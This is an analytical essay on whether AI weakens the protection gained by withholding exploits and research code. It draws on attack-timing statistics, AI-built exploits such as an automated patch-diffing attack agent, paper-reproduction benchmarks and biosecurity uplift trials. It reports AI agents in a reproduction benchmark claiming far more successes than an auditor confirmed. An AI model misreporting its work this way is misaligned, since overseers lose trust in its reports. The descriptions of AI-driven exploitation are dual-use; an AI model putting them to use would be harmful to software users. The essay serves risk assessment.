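If AI can write missing exploits and criminals can use it, more attacks should now begin before anyone has published an exploit. A single such attack is weak evidence of this, because at least half of the attacked flaws in the older datasets had no public exploit code. Better evidence would be a change in how quickly or how often attackers use newly patched flaws, or traces of AI in the tools that investigators recover.

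### How soon attacks begin

The best-known timing figure is Mandiant's estimate, in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), that the mean time to exploit was minus seven days in 2025. Mandiant counts from the release of a patch to the first known attack, according to *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), so a negative mean indicates that attacks came before the patch on average. The mean was 63 days in 2018–19, 32 in 2021–22, five in 2023 and minus one in 2024.

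The mean can fall simply because zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before a patch exists, make up a larger share of the total. It must include zero-days, since it couldn't be negative otherwise. Suppose attackers use zero-days an average of 20 days before the patch and N-days an average of 32 days after it. The mean is then about minus one day if 63 of 100 attacked flaws are zero-days, and minus seven if 75 are. These invented numbers reproduce the change from 2024 to 2025 without anyone building an exploit faster. Kutscher doesn't attribute the change to AI, and writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI".

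Withholding code can't prevent the first attack on a zero-day, since the attacker has an exploit before a researcher has anything to publish. It might still affect later attacks, which the mean time to exploit doesn't reflect. At least two groups attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before the patch came out in July 2025, and three more attacked it afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. This flaw has a negative time to exploit, yet withholding code could still have affected three of the five known groups.

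Google's counts of exploited flaws are more useful here because they separate zero-days from N-days. Attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives monthly averages, and subtracting the zero-days from the total gives the number of N-days.

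| Flaws exploited per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 or 12 |
| N-days | 2 or 3 | 5 to 7 |

The 2026 figures are uncertain because zero-days jumped to 22 in August, and the published average of 11 may not include that month. Either way, attackers used roughly twice as many N-days per month as in 2025, and the share of exploited flaws that were zero-days fell from about three-quarters to between 62% and 70%. This is the change one would expect if AI had made patches easier to exploit. Other things being equal, the same shift would also raise Mandiant's mean, so that widely cited figure could improve even as the problem got worse.

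Part of the increase probably comes from having more flaws to attack. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Greig also cites the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which had counted more than 67,000 new flaws by late September. That is about 7,600 a month, about 50% more than in January. If January was typical of 2025, disclosures grew by about half while the number of exploited N-days doubled.

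AI may account for some of the remainder. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) presents AI as measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. But on exploitation, the analysts Greig quotes say only that it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to have AI analyse patches, advisories and PoC code than to look for new zero-days. The monthly numbers are also small enough that a few busy groups could shift them.

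### Fast attacks with no sign of AI

Organised criminals often have exploits that nobody has published. VulnCheck linked 39 flaws to ransomware attacks in 2025, and in January 2026 about a third of them still had no public or commercial exploit code. The gangs must have written those exploits or obtained them privately, neither of which would have required AI.

On 17 March 2026, an advisory described a flaw in Langflow, a free tool for building AI agents, that let a stranger run code on any exposed Langflow server. Sysdig, a cloud security company, recorded the first attempted attacks within 20 hours, when no public proof of concept existed. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) quotes Sysdig's conclusion that such attacks are "becoming the norm rather than the exception". Sysdig sells protection against them, and one case can't establish a norm. But CISA confirmed that attacks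 took place when it added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws on 25 March.

Sysdig told SecurityWeek that the advisory contained enough detail to build an exploit without further research. The attackers plausibly built theirs that way, but this is an inference, because a sensor records an attack arriving and can't show how someone wrote it. They could also have studied the patch or already known about the flaw. There is no evidence that they used AI, and they may not have needed it, because the attack took a single web request. Because the flaw was so simple, withholding the code kept back very little that the advisory hadn't already disclosed.

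Publishing an exploit for Langflow would therefore have brought the first attack forward by less than a day. In the earlier model of patching, at τ = 10 days, a 20-hour delay removes about 8% of the exposure. Publication might have had a larger effect on the number of attackers. Sysdig saw attempts from only six internet addresses in the first 48 hours, which looks more like a few capable people than the many attackers who tend to follow a public exploit.

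Attackers were even faster with React2Shell, a flaw in the popular web-development toolkit React that became public in December 2025. State-backed groups targeted it within hours, according to Risky Bulletin's *APTs go after the React2Shell vulnerability within hours*. React is a far more attractive target than Langflow, and these groups depend least on other people's exploits, so the difference between a few hours and Langflow's 20 shouldn't be attributed to public code. Both cases show that a capable attacker can beat almost any patching schedule, but they are much weaker evidence about people who can't write an exploit themselves.

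In a third case, the only known use of AI was to find the flaw, a serious one in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. An AI agent built by the company Hacktron AI found it, and it became public in February 2026. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. The groups stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners, among other things. The timeline doesn't show whether the later five wrote their own exploits, used AI or copied someone else's. If they copied, withholding the code would have delayed their attacks by a few days at most, since the first group already had an exploit.

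### The exploits that AI probably wrote

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's quarterly *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* still described AI mainly as a way for attackers to work faster. It listed gains in studying targets, deceiving people and developing malware.

In the May 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a widely used web-based tool for managing servers. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once.

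Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, but it inferred this from the code. The script had tutorial-like explanations, a very tidy layout and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, or at least cleaned it up, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google also said that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, a kind that language models are good at noticing and older scanning tools tend to miss.

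Withholding code couldn't have changed the outcome, because the flaw wasn't public. If Google is right, the criminals' model did something harder than premise 2 requires, since it had no advisory or patch to work from. But the exploit was less powerful than those in the Firefox tests. It worked only for someone who already had a victim's username and password.

Google's November finding is much closer to what publishers fear. The new edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a system that Google named exploit_agent. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system continuously compares widely used software before and after each patch, infers what the patch fixed, then drafts an exploit and runs it, with no person involved. It combines leading commercial models with others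 that run on the attackers' own machines.

Investigators recovered the code, so AI's role is much clearer than in May. Stolen data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google infers from Russian comments in the code that the attackers speak Russian, but it has not named a group or a state. Its analysts also believe that this was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. The recovered code is better evidence of what its makers intended than of how often it worked, which is what a publisher would most want to know.

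This system starts from patches, so withholding exploits could not have prevented its attempts to write them. Withholding could still have protected users wherever the system failed to produce a working exploit, and even Mythos Preview often failed to do so in the laboratory. Google's analysts expect more such campaigns, partly because new exploits are easy to add to these systems. A published exploit would therefore help even an attacker who has automated exploit writing.

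Other cases suggest that attackers with AI still want published code. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check proof-of-concept exploits, and Google judged that the resulting arsenal would have been impractical to manage without AI. Checking these exploits used to limit how many a team could use, so each new one is more useful if a model does the checking.

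Attackers also use published code to run the AI itself. Google found them using the open-source frameworks CAIRN and PentAGI against an American aerospace organisation and targets across Asia. In October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warned of "machine-speed intrusions" by people using similar frameworks. Security testers use these dual-use frameworks to run authorised attacks, and the releases include working code. The attackers could presumably have built their own with a model's help, as the makers of exploit_agent did, but downloading one was less work.

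Some AI-generated public exploits are useless. After PHP, a language for building websites, received patches for two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and were probably AI-generated.

### The rest of an attack

The criminals in the May case had a working exploit and may still have failed. Google says that its discovery of the plan may have prevented the attack, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably interfered with the plan. Premise 4 of the argument, that people who can't write an exploit lack nothing else that matters, depends on how hard the other steps of an attack are, such as implementing the exploit and avoiding discovery.

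An attacker first has to find targets. This is fairly easy for flaws in servers, since anyone can scan the internet for machines running the affected program, and AI can take over the search. Unit 42 investigated an attacker whose agent, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek, found vulnerable targets, collected exploit tools and launched attacks without human help. However, the confirmed damage came from exploitation the attacker did by hand. The attacker had automated much of an attack but still depended on other people's existing code, so whether an exploit was published could well have made a difference.

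The exploit then has to reach the target. An attacker can send it directly to a Langflow server that is open to the internet, but a browser exploit does nothing until someone opens the attacker's web page. This step often involves deceiving people, and models help with that too. Google has seen attackers ask models to map the staff of large companies so that they could send convincing messages to employees with access to sensitive systems.

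Avoiding detection is harder to assess, because AI seems to help some attackers and expose others. Google found malware padded with harmless AI-generated code to disguise its purpose. But according to Otto, fully automated tools trade stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. Those traces are a serious problem for spies, but matter less to a thief who can copy a database in ten minutes. In the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the intruders had typically been inside for 122 days before anyone noticed.

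Criminals once needed further skills to make money from a break-in, but they can now leave that step to others. Kutscher describes a division of labour in which one group breaks in and hands the access to another, which then demands a ransom or steals data. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Mandiant found that 30% of the ransomware operations it investigated began with an earlier intrusion by someone else, up from 15% a year earlier. So a newcomer who can produce exploits with AI but doesn't know how to extort a company may have a ready buyer for the access.

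This trade makes premise 4 more plausible for a competent criminal than it would seem from a list of the necessary steps. It helps a novice less, because they would still have to find the buyers and persuade them that the access is real.

Attackers can also get in without any exploit. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), exploits were the most common starting point for intrusions, but they began 32% of them. Fraudulent phone calls began another 11%. The report draws on Mandiant's own investigations of targeted attacks, so other firms see a different mixture. In Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), 43.9% of incidents involved valid accounts without multi-factor authentication. Withholding an exploit from someone who could just as easily use a stolen password may change the method of the attack without preventing it.

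### The flaws that nobody attacks

Most flaws never come under attack, which could be used to argue that it hardly matters whether AI can write exploits for them. Google's 141 exploited flaws are about 0.2% of the new flaws disclosed in 2026. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, which uses a different count, gives 0.8% for 2025. Rapid7 (2026) also found that attackers relied mainly on proven methods and picked flaws that offered easy, repeatable access, instead of pursuing every new one.

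These numbers are a good reason not to expect attacks to grow in proportion to the number of exploits AI can write. Attackers already ignore most flaws that have public exploits, so if a model produced exploits for a thousand obscure flaws, they would probably ignore nearly all of them.

But attackers choose flaws partly by how much work an exploit takes, so the percentage can rise when exploits take less work. Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, compared with 71 in 2024, and its 0.8% was up from less than 0.1% in 2022. The increase began before models could write exploits well, so AI can't explain all of it, and better detection may explain some.

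The average is also a poor guide to the flaws that publishers worry about, such as one in a popular server, because those flaws aren't typical. Rapid7 counted flaws that had no confirmed attack even though EPSS, a prediction system developed by Jacobs and colleagues, gave them at least a 70% chance of one. The count fell from 338 in 2024 to 65 in 2025. Changes in the scoring could explain part of the fall, but attackers seem to be leaving fewer attractive flaws alone. A publisher who withholds an exploit for such a flaw should assume that someone is already trying to write one.

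## Rebuilding research software from a paper

A paper published without its code often omits settings that the program depends on, and readers who rebuild the program may have no quick way to tell whether they got it right. An attacker rebuilding an exploit has more to go on, because a patch shows where the flaw is and a crash confirms that the attacker has triggered it.

Suppose a paper describes a program that uses writing style to identify who wrote anonymous posts. The police could use it to trace threats, but a government could use it to find dissidents, so the researchers publish the method without the code. A coding model could probably write some version of the program in an afternoon. That version would print a name for every post even if it was very inaccurate. To check its accuracy, the user would need posts by known authors and a published accuracy figure to compare with.

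Such errors are easy to miss. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) describes test code for a home-built language model. The code ran without error messages, although the step meant to restore an earlier version of the model did nothing.

### How much of a paper AI can rebuild

The standard early test of this skill is OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), in which AI agents had to write code from scratch for 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference and repeat the experiments. The agents couldn't look at the original code, but they had clarifications from the papers' authors, which a researcher deliberately withholding code would be unlikely to provide. The team ran each agent's code on a fresh machine, and an AI judge graded it against requirements that the papers' authors had helped to write, 8,316 requirements in all.

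Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the main test, with an average score of 21.0%. Scores include partial credit, so this doesn't mean that the model replicated a fifth of the papers. Starace and colleagues also recruited machine learning PhD students and graduates. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. o1 was ahead at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, while the people kept improving.

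A year later, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, reported 29.5% for GPT-5.5 and 33.7% for their own system, which ran on the open-weight model GLM-5. They allowed 24 hours per paper instead of 12 and used a different AI judge, so the scores aren't strictly comparable with those from 2025. But the gain is much smaller than the rise on CyberGym, the test of crashing programs, where scores went from 9% to 85% in little more than a year.

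Models have improved faster at writing the code than at reproducing the results. PaperBench has an easier version that grades the code without running it. In 2025 o1 scored 43.4% on this version, and *ReproAgent* (2026) reports 73.7% for a system built on Claude. Models can now write most of the code these papers require, but much less of it produces the published results.

Newer models show the same weakness in other sciences. *PaperBenchX* (2026) tested ten AI agents on 93 papers from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. GPT-6 Astra came first with 59% of the available credit, but it scored above 90%, the threshold for full reproduction, on only 13 papers (14%). It earned 73% of the credit for setting up the experiment and 69% for running it, but only 53% for showing that the results supported the paper's claim. For 71 of the papers, no agent achieved full reproduction.

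But someone who wants to misuse a program doesn't need to match the published figures. If the original identifies the right author 80% of the time and the copy does so 70% of the time, the copy is still dangerous. Full reproduction is therefore too strict a standard for judging how well an omission protects people, but partial credit is too lenient, because a program can earn a lot of it and still not work. *PaperBenchX* describes runs that finished normally but reached the wrong conclusion because the agent had set up the experiment incorrectly.

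### The same agents with and without the code

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) came close to directly testing what withholding code achieves. They sorted 100 machine-learning papers from a 2025 conference by what their authors had released, then asked four AI agents to reproduce one central result from each. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall.

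| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| Data but no code | 33 | 4 (12%) |

The agent succeeded more than three times as often when it had everything as when it lacked the code. But each row contains different papers, and those published without code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons. The papers in the top row also came with weights, so the agent didn't have to train a model. Comparing the lower two rows better isolates the effect of the code, but the difference there is only five papers, which could be chance.

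The best agent on the papers without code, Muse Spark 1.2, reproduced 15% of them. Salunkhe and colleagues didn't test any Claude, GPT or Gemini models, which would probably have done better. On *PaperBenchX*, GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 papers and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reproduced seven. People have done better still, though on different papers and by a different standard of success. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a project, published in 2019, that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original code, so missing code clearly didn't stop a skilled and patient person.

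An attempt cost about $12 on average, and the failed ones used only 29% of the computing time available to them, so neither money nor computing power limited the agents. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write code for the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The successful agents checked the parts they had rebuilt before devoting computing time to them.

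The agents also overstated their success. They claimed 128 successes, but the AI auditor that graded them confirmed only 73. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43, of which the auditor confirmed 10. This weakens the argument that AI has removed the obstacle, because the people whom missing code used to stop are those who can't program, and they would have the most trouble telling real successes from false ones.

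### Copying a program that can still be run

AI does much better when it can compare its work with the original. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with the AI-evaluation organisation METR, a model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The model can run the original any number of times, and it gets the documentation and some example tests. Epoch AI counts a program as rebuilt only if the new version's output is identical to the original's on every test, including tests the model hasn't seen.

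Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need two to 17 weeks. The toolkit doesn't strictly count as solved, because the best versions failed one of 2,001 tests. Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, though every model failed on the most complex programs. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to a passage that Clark (2026) quotes.

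All of these programs are open source, so some may have been in the models' training data. Epoch AI can't rule out that this helped, but the models also rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized.

A researcher who hides the source code but lets people download and run the program gives them an excellent way to check a rebuilt copy. For ordinary software of moderate size, hiding the source may therefore offer little protection. Withholding the program as well would protect it better, but honest users would have nothing to run.

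### What papers leave out by accident

Papers omit many details even when nobody is trying to hide anything. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared 8,921 requirements from PaperBench with the text of the papers and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. About a quarter of the gaps were missing hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training a model.

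The code is often the only complete record of these choices. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) examined agents that had failed to match a published survey analysis. Many of the failures came from four decisions about preparing the data, such as how to treat people who gave no answer about their income. Neither the survey paper nor its supplement mentioned these decisions, but the archived code showed all four. The number of people in the analysis changed by up to about 1,000 depending on what an agent guessed. So a researcher who withholds code may also be withholding many small decisions without realising it.

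A model can guess missing settings and try them in turn, but it needs some way to recognise the right ones. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) found that 11 of 13 astronomy papers in *Nature* left at least one choice unspecified. For another astronomy paper, the researchers followed twelve different routes through the analysis. All twelve ran, and they gave distances from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). One matched the published value of about 2.70. Without that value, a reader would have no reason to prefer any of the twelve answers, and even with it, a match could be a coincidence.

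Detailed results in a paper can help someone rebuild withheld code, because they can check their copy against those results. Leaving the results out would make the copy harder to check, but it would also prevent other scientists from judging whether the method works.

The gaps matter more in some fields than in others. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) found that agents could recover many social-science results from a paper's text and data alone. A typical analysis of survey data takes less code and computing than training a model, so there is less to get wrong. In materials science, agents more often skipped necessary steps or departed from the method, according to *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026).

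Agents still often fail when the gaps in a paper are filled. When Liu and colleagues repackaged papers and their code with much fuller documentation, agents' success rate rose from 57.4% to 64.4%. The gain is modest, and the team reporting it is promoting the new format.

### Which missing pieces a coding model can supply

A researcher can withhold more than code and settings. Training the program that identifies anonymous authors would also require writing samples and computing power. Someone with a copy of the resulting weights could use them immediately.

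| Missing piece | Can a coding model supply it? |
|---|---|
| Code | Often, though the result may not work properly |
| Settings | By trial and error, if there is a result to check against |
| Data | It can help to collect public data, but it can't recreate private records or new measurements |
| Trained weights | Only by training again, which takes data and computing power |
| Computing power | No, someone has to pay for it |

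Premise 2 is therefore strongest for a paper that withholds only code, uses public data and reports enough results to check a rebuilt version against. It is weakest when the data are private or the training is expensive, because better programming does little to overcome either obstacle.

### GPT-2 and its replicas

OpenAI withheld most of these pieces in 2019, before coding models could have helped anyone replace them. In February it announced GPT-2, a text-writing model with about 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version with 124 million. It released larger versions in May and August. OpenAI also withheld the training data and the code for assembling it because it considered releasing them too risky, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

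By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models published a full-size replica. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain that they adapted the public code of Grover, a similar model, so they had little to write from scratch. They collected their own training text from public web pages and had to guess how OpenAI had filtered its own. The replica still performed about as well as the original on most of the standard tests they used.

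Training cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, and Google provided the computing power. For these students, getting computing power was probably a bigger obstacle than writing the code. Withholding everything else delayed a public replica by about six months.

Connor Leahy also built a replica in 2019 but kept it private. One reason, he explained in *Addendum*, was that even an imperfect model might save someone much of the computing needed to train a better one. But once one replica was public, keeping others private made little difference, and the same is true of exploits.

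No software patch can protect people from machine-written text, so the six months were useful only if people prepared in the meantime. OpenAI and its partners studied misuse and ways of detecting the text. In August, OpenAI reported that automatic detectors were right at most about 95% of the time, but it thought they might need to reach 99.9%. It released the full model in November. Other developers had released larger models by then, but OpenAI had kept to its schedule to give researchers "a test case of a full staged release process".

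The cost of computing then fell as well. By 2024, training a GPT-2-class model cost around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). That model may have been smaller than the full GPT-2, so the two prices aren't directly comparable. Still, an omission that relies on the cost of computing to deter misuse gets weaker every year, even if AI writes none of the missing code.

### A drug-discovery model turned toward toxic molecules

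In 2022 Urbina and colleagues, who worked for a small drug-discovery company, described how they had taken software that normally steers away from toxic molecules and made it seek them, for a conference on chemical and biological weapons. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They did not make any of the molecules.

The researchers let the article's reviewers see the full method but left some details out of the published version. They did not expect this to stop a capable person, and pointed out that similar software and suitable data were easy to obtain. They wrote that causing serious harm would still take some knowledge of chemistry or toxicology, but that machine learning had dramatically lowered the technical threshold, because working with the models required only the ability to code and to understand the output.

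A coding model now supplies much of the first skill, so withholding the details probably protects less than it did in 2022. It may never have protected much. In Bostrom's terms, the experiment was closer to an idea hazard than a data hazard, because a specialist who heard the idea could work out the rest.

The expertise needed to interpret the output is harder to replace than the code. The software only predicts that a molecule is toxic, and a badly rebuilt copy could produce a list of predictions that is just as long but worthless. Someone without the relevant training would be unlikely to notice, and even an expert would need a laboratory to find out which predictions were true.

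## Uplift studies, and missing steps that are not code

Premise 4 is that people who couldn't write the withheld code lack nothing else that matters. Whether this is true depends on what people complete with a model's help, which can differ a lot from what the model can write. Most of the direct evidence comes from biology, where AI companies and government institutes have run trials with human participants.

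### What an uplift study measures

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026). The model answered fixed benchmark questions by itself, so the result doesn't show that a novice would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or be able to carry out a right one. Companies also ask experts to question a model and judge whether its answers would help an attacker. This can uncover dangerous answers, but the experts already know what a good answer looks like.

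In an uplift study, some people attempt a task with AI and others attempt the same task without it. Ideally, researchers assign people at random, so that the two groups differ only in their tools. The group without AI is the control group, and the uplift is the difference between the groups' results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word doesn't specify the study's design, what the study estimates or even the direction of the effect.

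The result depends on what the controls may use. Almost anyone with a model would look impressive compared with people who have no tools, so most studies give the controls the internet without AI. In the largest laboratory trial, described below, controls could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but couldn't post on them or message anyone. Outside a trial, a novice without AI could ask a friend who works in a laboratory, so AI might add less than such a trial suggests.

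Uplift studies also don't directly measure the benefit of withholding something, because they keep the published material the same and vary whether people have AI.

A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Suppose two of ten people succeed without AI and four of ten with it. AI may have doubled the success rate, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 63% of the time. The participants may also have used the model badly, or it may have refused to help them. In those cases, the null result is evidence only about those people and that model, and a better model or a little practice could change it.

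### Early trials of planning

In the first controlled studies, people wrote plans and experts graded them. RAND, an American research institute, assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64, so chance would often produce a gap as large), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The models dated from summer 2023, and their refusals caused trouble for some teams.

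OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students in early 2024, using a version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, the model helped experts more than students, which is the opposite of what one would expect if AI mainly replaced expertise.

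Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 produced a much larger effect, which Gupta and colleagues list as a 2.53-fold improvement in planning. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter protections, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* points out that such trials had only about eight to ten participants. In Anthropic's 2026 trial, PhD-level biologists earned 64% of the available score with AI and 37% with the internet alone, though the graders didn't consider even the best plans fully viable.

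Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a larger study of plans involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first three domains, participants had taken at least one relevant college course but hadn't finished a degree in the subject. Experts rated some instructions in their AI-assisted plans as equal to an expert's. But the researchers confirmed a material uplift over public tools only in the radiological domain.

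In the study, one group planned with the model from the start, while another planned without it on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. The group that revised is closer to someone who has most of a method and needs the rest. But no group revised its plan without AI, so the trial can't separate the model's contribution on the second day from the benefit of another day's work.

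### Novices in the laboratory

A plan that experts consider sound may still fail when a novice carries it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tested this with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology. Some had only the internet, while the others could also use OpenAI's o1. The difference between the groups was not significant, as expected with so few people, but the pilot showed how such a trial could work.

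Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a far larger trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks without being taught the techniques. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers gave 77 people access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 only the internet.

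Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with any effect from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

Almost everyone had expected more people to finish. The team designed the trial assuming that 19% of the controls and 40% of the AI users would do so. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction). Hong and colleagues quote forecasts of 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

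AI users did somewhat better on intermediate measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the controls, and they finished about six days sooner. AI users also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. Using a statistical model that combines all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance, but it is much better at detecting a modest benefit.

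The participants could have got more from the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, which suggests that encouraging people to use it more wouldn't have changed much.

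The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, which someone working in secret would have to obtain, and the participants never had to combine the tasks into a single project.

### Was it the hands or the advice?

Many people read the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which a chatbot can't convey. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tested this interpretation against the participants' conversations and notebooks. They focused on a task in which participants had to analyse information on a computer to choose the right materials before starting the manual work.

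Of the 29 AI users who used the right materials and a suitable method in their final attempt, 12 (41%) completed the task. In the original records, the success rate for this handwork appeared to be 12 of 56 (21%), which made it look like the main obstacle. That rate was based on the 56 of 60 AI users requesting materials who were recorded as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several options and later used the wrong ones.

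If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task. That figure is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the handwork. Still, a large part of the failure came from a step done at a keyboard, where the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. The trial therefore probably underestimates the uplift from today's models, though nobody can tell by how much without repeating the trial.

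Better advice may already be helping novices. AISI has found in internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have AI, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute only mentioned this work in its December 2025 report and said it hoped to release more. That finding is also weaker than a finding of uplift, because some of the controls in Active Site's trial succeeded too.

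### Biology and security at a keyboard

AI made a large difference on biology problems that people can solve entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of these problems. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with AI and without it. Another 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long task, either with AI or without it. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, and its users did better on seven of the eight sets.

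Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the comparison somewhat favors the novices because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models did better alone than with a novice on many sets, so some participants presumably rejected good answers or failed to ask for them. Nearly 90% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, which supports premise 3 for this kind of work.

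On the one task where AI users did no better, the researchers gave everyone a published paper describing the system the task was based on. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, too close to count as a difference. The researchers suspect that AI mainly helps people find the right literature, so it added little once they had the paper. If so, withholding a document would hinder someone less if they had a model. But this was one task out of several, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for human participants, and they didn't run a version without the paper.

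Trials of people doing security work are much scarcer. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) reuses data from a study by Basque and colleagues, in which 48 people worked out what compiled programs do. According to *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025), the study used two competition-style challenges and an AI assistant based mainly on GPT-4o. Understanding a program is a useful step toward exploiting it, but far short of an attack. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) follows a student with no hacking experience who used an AI system that coordinates security tools. It is a case study of one person, so it can't measure uplift.

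In computer security, the strongest evidence about premise 4 therefore still comes from attack records, which show what attackers did but not what they would have done without AI. A trial like Active Site's would be easier to run in security than in biology because it would need a practice network instead of an equipped laboratory.

### Why the results look so different

Some of the apparent conflict between the keyboard and laboratory trials comes from how researchers report their results. The table shows the main estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

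| Study | Task | Effect of AI | What the number compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 (2.63–6.87) | Odds |
| AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Writing a laboratory plan | 4.7 (2.8–7.9) | Odds |
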